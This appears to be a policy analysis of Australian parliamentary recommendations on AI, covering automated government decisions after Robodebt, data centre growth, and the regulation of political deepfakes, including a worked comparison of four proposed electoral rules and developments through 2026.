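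Recommendation 12 was to adopt the Robodebt royal commission's proposals for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor those decisions. Recommendation 11 would give people a right to request meaningful information about how a largely automated decision with serious effects was made. Such a right might have exposed the scheme's income averaging sooner, though the debts would still have been unlawful.

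McGrath and Reynolds withheld their final position on Recommendation 11 until the Attorney-General's Department had finished a consultation on automated decisions. But that consultation was about decisions by government, whereas the Privacy Act also covers many businesses, so it gave the senators little reason to delay a view on whether a bank should have to explain an automated refusal of a loan. They noted that the consultation also affected Recommendation 12, but the committee had already asked for it to inform the framework in that recommendation.

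The Greens supported both recommendations but wanted software to decide alone only where the person affected would be "better off". Software could then approve a pension, but a person would have to be involved in refusing one or raising a debt. This would focus human attention on the decisions most likely to cause harm. The rule is harder to apply when people compete for a limited number of places, because approving one applicant may mean refusing another. Human involvement also might not have prevented Robodebt, since officials could have applied the same unlawful averaging themselves. Human reviewers also tend to rely too much on software, which the Department of Health called "automation bias" in its evidence to the committee.

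By April 2026 the government had accepted the royal commission's two recommendations, but it was still developing the framework and considering the right to request information about individual decisions. A more limited rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must then describe in their privacy policies the kinds of largely automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information they use to make them. A bank, for example, will have to disclose that software decides some loan applications, but the rule does not entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation. Dynamic Business's account of the joint committee's report mentions no recommendation on automated government decisions.

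### Data centres

Recommendation 13 was for a "coordinated, holistic approach" to the growth of AI infrastructure, to make that growth sustainable, valuable to Australians and in the national interest. The Coalition senators supported it without comment. It was easy to support because it contained no targets and no rule for cases where a profitable data centre would strain a region's water or electricity supply.

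The Greens were more specific. They wanted building standards and benchmarks for energy and water use, incentives to use renewable energy, water recycling, more efficient code, plans for reusing and recycling hardware, and reports on environmental effects over a data centre's whole life. They suggested no figures for the benchmarks. Benchmarks and reports would let officials compare projects and identify wasteful ones, but would not limit the industry's total consumption, which could keep rising even if each new data centre were more efficient than the last.

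In its April 2026 response, the government welcomed the industry's growth, noting that Australia had attracted US$6.7 billion of data centre investment in 2024, the second-highest amount in the world. It acknowledged that conventional cooling can use tens of millions of litres of water a year. Even so, it was relying on voluntary principles that it was developing with the states and territories, and it was exploring coordinated approvals for projects that followed them. In March it had also published its expectations for data centres, which Webb and colleagues describe as guidance rather than binding law.

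The government's July legislative plans included binding requirements for large data centres. Morrow (2026) notes in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* that the government offered incentives for local data centres while refusing to exempt AI developers from copyright. Developers are less likely to pay for data centres to train models in Australia if they cannot lawfully obtain the training material there. Webb and colleagues call copyright a "critical dependency" for this investment.

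Bledsoe (2026) writes in *WTF now?! #56* that the joint committee's October advice to the prime minister covered copyright and data centres. Telecompaper reported that the committee backed investment in data centres and local computing power in its final report. The government could still put the Greens' energy and water benchmarks into its planned law.

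## Regulating AI content in election campaigns

Australian electoral law requires campaigners to identify themselves but mostly leaves them free to mislead. In May 2024 Tom Rogers, then the Electoral Commissioner, told the committee that this applied to deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, audio or video of people doing or saying things they never did. "If it's authorised, it's currently lawful," he said, as The Canberra Times reported. Section 321D of the Commonwealth Electoral Act requires electoral matter, meaning communication intended mainly to influence how people vote, to state who authorised it. Section 329 prohibits material likely to mislead people about casting a vote, and the courts have read it narrowly. A deepfake of a party leader announcing an invented policy would breach neither section if it carried a proper authorisation.

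A politician shown in a deepfake video could still go to court for an injunction or damages. But someone can easily upload the video again after a court orders its removal. Many Australians also vote before election day, so a correction may come too late for them.

Rogers wanted clear warnings on AI-generated election material but did not ask for a blanket ban, according to AAP's *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads*. He also did not want the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) to judge whether political claims were true, because he saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality".

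### The interim report's five recommendations

In Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the main chapter of the October interim report, the committee thought it nearly certain that people would try to spread AI-generated disinformation at the next federal election, due by May 2025. It also thought there was probably too little time to design, consult on and pass a law before then. It therefore recommended that the government:

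1. implement voluntary codes on watermarking and credentialling AI-generated content before that election
2. review possible laws on political deepfakes, including mandatory codes and bans during election periods, in time to legislate before the following election
3. make any such laws complement the mandatory guardrails, a bill on online misinformation and planned laws on truth in political advertising
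4. apply the guardrails to AI systems used in elections and politics
5. look at ways to improve Australians' understanding of AI.

A watermark is a signal in the content, often invisible, that identifies it as AI-generated. Credentials are information attached to the content about who made it, when and with what tools. The committee doubted that voluntary codes would be enough, and the evidence it heard supports that doubt. People who intend to deceive can remove a watermark or use software that does not add one, and an invisible watermark does not alert a casual viewer.

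The committee was more interested in a ban like South Korea's, but did not know how to protect satire or who would enforce the ban, given the AEC's reluctance. It also worried about the implied freedom of political communication, which the High Court has found in the Constitution and which limits laws that burden political speech. InnovationAus' *Inquiry stops short of election ban on AI deepfakes* reported that the government was already seeking advice on a South Korean-style ban.

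### The Coalition's position in October and November

Responding to these recommendations in October, McGrath and Reynolds did not oppose voluntary codes in principle, or the use of the guardrails in elections, but they reserved their final position on both until they could assess the United States' policy response after its election. In November they opposed the codes and agreed with applying the guardrails.

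The Coalition senators' other positions changed little. They supported a review of possible laws but not a rushed bill. They opposed the third recommendation because they rejected the misinformation bill and any law on truth in political advertising. They did not oppose education about AI, provided the government consulted the opposition extensively on its design.

Free speech was their main concern on both occasions. In October they argued that distinguishing truth from opinion and falsehood is "inherently subjective", and that the public should do it rather than the government. This is a serious objection to letting officials decide whether a claim about tax policy is misleading. It applies less well to deepfakes, because whether a politician spoke certain words is a question of fact, though it can be hard to settle during a campaign. In Slovakia in 2023, a party leader and a journalist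 immediately disputed a recording of them supposedly discussing illicit election tactics, but investigators determined only later that it was synthetic. A politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. But these concerns give little reason to oppose voluntary watermarks, which do not stop anyone from speaking.

By November, McGrath and Reynolds could also cite the US election. The committee's final report had found that AI appeared not to have had a significant effect on the election, and that there were relatively few reports of deepfakes. The two senators concluded that AI disinformation was unlikely to be an imminent risk to Australia's democracy. That was a reasonable argument against emergency legislation. However, in October they had wanted to learn from the different policies of US states, but in November they didn't discuss any of them. State laws, the platforms' own rules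 or a lack of interest among campaigners could have kept the number of deepfakes small, and each explanation would have had different implications for Australia.

The senators added a third reason, concerning the Electoral Communications Bill, which the government had introduced on 18 November, between their two statements. The bill would have required a statement on electoral material that was "substantially or entirely created or modified using digital technology". It specified that digital technology included AI but defined neither term. The senators pointed out that even the committee's definition of AI could cover predictive text and image adjustments. They predicted that people would put the statement on all their material to avoid penalties for leaving it off.

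The senators used this objection to oppose voluntary codes, although it was an objection to a mandatory statement. They described the first four recommendations as largely in favour of mandatory credentialling or prohibitions, but the first was only for voluntary codes. A voluntary code could adopt a narrow definition, and companies that disliked it would not have to sign. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the senators' agreement on the guardrails, which would need a definition of AI at least as much as a label would.

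### What the Electoral Communications Bill would have banned

The bill would have gone further than the disclosure statement by prohibiting people from authorising electoral matter that purported to be factual but was "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", including deepfakes. Brookes (2024), in *Govt's election deepfake ban to ‘languish’ until 2026*, reported exceptions for opinion, satire, art, education, professional news and private communications.

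A 15-member panel led by a retired Federal Court judge would have made initial decisions within two days. It could have asked a campaigner to change or remove material, but would have needed the Federal Court to enforce the request. Fines could have reached $330,000. The panel would have been part of the AEC but acted independently of it, presumably to protect the commission's reputation for neutrality.

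The ban would not have started until 2026. At most, the disclosure statement would have applied at the 2025 election, so a campaigner could have lawfully run a deceptive deepfake with a label on it.

### The Greens' and Pocock's bans

Shoebridge and Pocock both wanted a ban in time for that election. Shoebridge had proposed amendments to the interim report for a temporary ban on political deepfakes. The ban would have applied from the issue of the writs, which formally starts an election, until the day after the vote. It would have exempted parody, satire, fair criticism, news reporting and legal proceedings, and the law would have expired when the new Parliament began.

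The Australian Greens described the ban as focused on "unauthorised AI-generated videos of candidates". "Unauthorised" could mean that the video lacks the authorisation required by the Electoral Act, or that the candidate has not agreed to it. Shoebridge almost certainly meant without the candidate's agreement, because one paragraph earlier he had complained that a deepfake of the prime minister would be legal if "properly authorised under the Electoral Act". A ban only on videos without that authorisation would leave his example legal and would mostly prohibit what the law already prohibited.

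Pocock asked Parliament to prohibit "any generative AI content" in election material, particularly deepfake videos and cloned voices. He argued that Australia had held 47 federal elections without generative AI and could hold one more while it worked out permanent rules. In November he asked the government to amend the Electoral Communications Bill to ban the use of AI in electoral matter, without limiting the ban to generative AI.

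Pocock described his approach as consistent with South Korea's, but the South Korean ban was narrower, prohibiting the making or distribution of deepfakes for election campaigning in the 90 days before the vote. Authorities identified 388 violations before the April 2024 election and had the material taken down. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told the committee that South Korea had also given its regulator the resources to enforce the law and worked closely with social media companies to remove material quickly. Australia would have had only a few months to arrange similar enforcement, and its electoral commission did not want to police political content.

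### One campaign under four rules

Suppose a candidate publishes four things in the last fortnight of a campaign, all properly authorised. The first is a leaflet that a volunteer typed using predictive text. The second is a photograph of the candidate in which an AI tool has brightened the sky. The third is a deepfake video of the opponent as a medieval king, which is obviously a joke. The fourth is a radio advertisement in which a clone of the opponent's voice promises to close the local hospital.

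| Material | Law in 2024 | Bill's disclosure statement | Greens' ban | Pocock's ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet typed with predictive text | Legal | Probably not needed for the predictive text alone | Legal | Possibly banned |
| Retouched photograph | Legal | Probably not needed for a small change | Legal | Probably banned |
| Satirical deepfake | Legal | Needed, unless the satire exception applies | Legal | Banned |
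| Cloned voice of the opponent | Legal under the Electoral Act | Needed | Banned, if the ban covers audio | Banned |

It is unclear whether the Greens' ban would cover the cloned voice, because Shoebridge spoke of political deepfakes in general but then specified videos. Otherwise, his ban would separate the harmful item from the harmless ones quite well, because it depends on whether the content fakes a candidate, not on which software the campaign used.

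McGrath and Reynolds quoted the words "substantially or entirely" but did not consider how much those words would limit the disclosure requirement. AI that predicts a few words of a leaflet does not substantially create it, and AI that brightens the sky in a photograph does not substantially modify it, so their examples do not show that everyone would need a label.

They could have made a better argument from the words "digital technology". A campaign that designs a leaflet on a computer has arguably created it entirely with digital technology, even if it used no AI. A sensible court might reject that reading, but a campaign manager facing a large fine would have little reason to test it when the statement would cost almost nothing to print. Some candidates might worry that the statement made an honest photograph look fake, but that worry would fade once most campaigns used it. The Coalition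 senators were therefore probably right that many campaigns would label nearly everything, and voters would then learn little from the label. Even with the label on the radio advertisement, listeners would not learn from it that the opponent had never promised to close the hospital.

Better drafting could largely fix this. Parliament could require a label only on realistic depictions of things that people did not say or do, and specify that the label must identify what is fake. The definition matters more for Pocock's ban, because a campaign that misjudges a broad ban may have to withdraw an honest leaflet, while one that misjudges a broad labelling rule only prints an unnecessary sentence. His ban is also more vulnerable than a labelling rule to a challenge under the implied freedom, because it would prohibit the satirical video.

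### The 2025 election

The bill never came to a vote. Government and Coalition members defeated a crossbench attempt to send it to an inquiry, and it lapsed on 28 March 2025, when the House of Representatives was dissolved for the election, according to Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* (2024). Australians voted in May without a ban or a disclosure rule. The government's April 2026 response mentions no voluntary election codes either. It cites a guide to labelling AI-generated content, but the government wrote that guide for businesses and released it in December 2025, after the election. The AEC did expand its Stop and Consider campaign, which teaches voters to check information about the electoral process.

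The Australian Government reported that the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of federal agencies, assessed after the election that AI had not interfered with its delivery and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results. According to AAP, Devon Whittle told a later parliamentary inquiry that Russia had spread content about Australia online to influence chatbots' answers, but that this did not seem to have had a direct effect. None of the four rules in the example would have covered this, because a chatbot's answer is not an authorised advertisement.

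The result supports the Coalition's view that the danger was not imminent, and it weakens the case for having rushed a ban through Parliament. It is much weaker evidence about later elections. If a seriously damaging deepfake had a one-in-four chance of appearing at each election, three elections in four would pass without one. AI tools have also become cheaper and more convincing since May 2025. The taskforce's published finding concerned the delivery of the election and trust in its results, so it does not show whether fakes changed votes in a close seat.

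### New bills and the same gap

In July 2025, Pocock introduced a Senate bill with the same official summary as the government's lapsed bill (Parliament of Australia, *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)*, 2025). He did not revive his ban on all AI in election material. The independent MP Zali Steggall introduced a similar bill in the House of Representatives.

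On 24 November 2025 he introduced another, the My Face, My Rights Bill, which would apply to everyone all year round. It covers realistic images, audio or video that falsely depict an Australian's face or voice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025*. David Pocock's *New bill to protect identity in deepfake future* (2025) explains that people could complain about deepfakes shared without their consent. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, could order their removal, and courts could impose civil penalties. Like the Greens' ban, the bill depends on consent and on what the content depicts. It would not cover the leaflet in the example but could cover the cloned voice.

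The government abandoned its own bill, citing the AEC's concern that disputes with parties over their advertising might damage the commission's reputation for impartiality. In June 2026, Steggall tried to address this concern with a bill that would create a separate political advertising standards board and require labels on AI-generated content, according to McKay's *MP Zali Stegall makes bid against political deepfakes and campaign disinformation*. McKay wrote that the bill would probably have prohibited parts of the "Fire the Liar" campaign by One Nation, a right-wing party. One Nation supporters had promoted the campaign with AI fakes, including one of Albanese looking at the slogan on the sails of the Sydney Opera House.

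Other parties have used AI in state politics too. In Victoria in 2026, the Liberals ran deepfake advertisements based on rumours that the Labor premier napped during the workday, and Labor published one in which two rival leaders appeared to threaten to "Americanise" health care. These examples come from The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), an opinion article from the Australia Institute, a think tank that supports truth in political advertising laws. An exemption for satire is difficult to apply to advertisements like these, because a party can present an attack as a joke and still hope that voters believe some of it.

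South Australia has gone further than the federal Parliament. Before its March 2026 election, it banned deepfake election advertisements that show people, without their permission, doing things they did not do, with penalties of up to $5,000. It also requires clear labels on political advertisements that use AI (Region, 2025). These rules combine something close to the Greens' ban with a disclosure requirement, although $5,000 is a small sum for a well-funded campaign.

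At the federal level, the gap Rogers described was still open in October 2026. His successor, Jeff Pope, told the joint committee on AI that the AEC could stop a deepfake of a senior government figure giving false instructions for completing a ballot paper. It could not act against one of the prime minister handing "a bag of cash to someone dodgy", a scenario the committee had put to him. Pope suggested requiring deepfakes to be labelled by law but warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom, according to The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026). In its November report, the joint committee supported giving people more control over how AI-generated content uses their image and voice, according to a consumer education executive quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. The frontier AI regulator that Albanese announced that month is for companies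 that develop models rather than campaigners who use them.

The government has said it will consider changes to electoral law after an inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters, which reviews each federal election. According to The Southern Wire (2026), the committee's interim report in June 2026 made 13 recommendations, including stricter rules for conduct at polling places, but left generative AI in electoral material for a final report due in November. The 2024 Senate committee wanted any legislation on political deepfakes in place before the next federal election, which is due by 2028.
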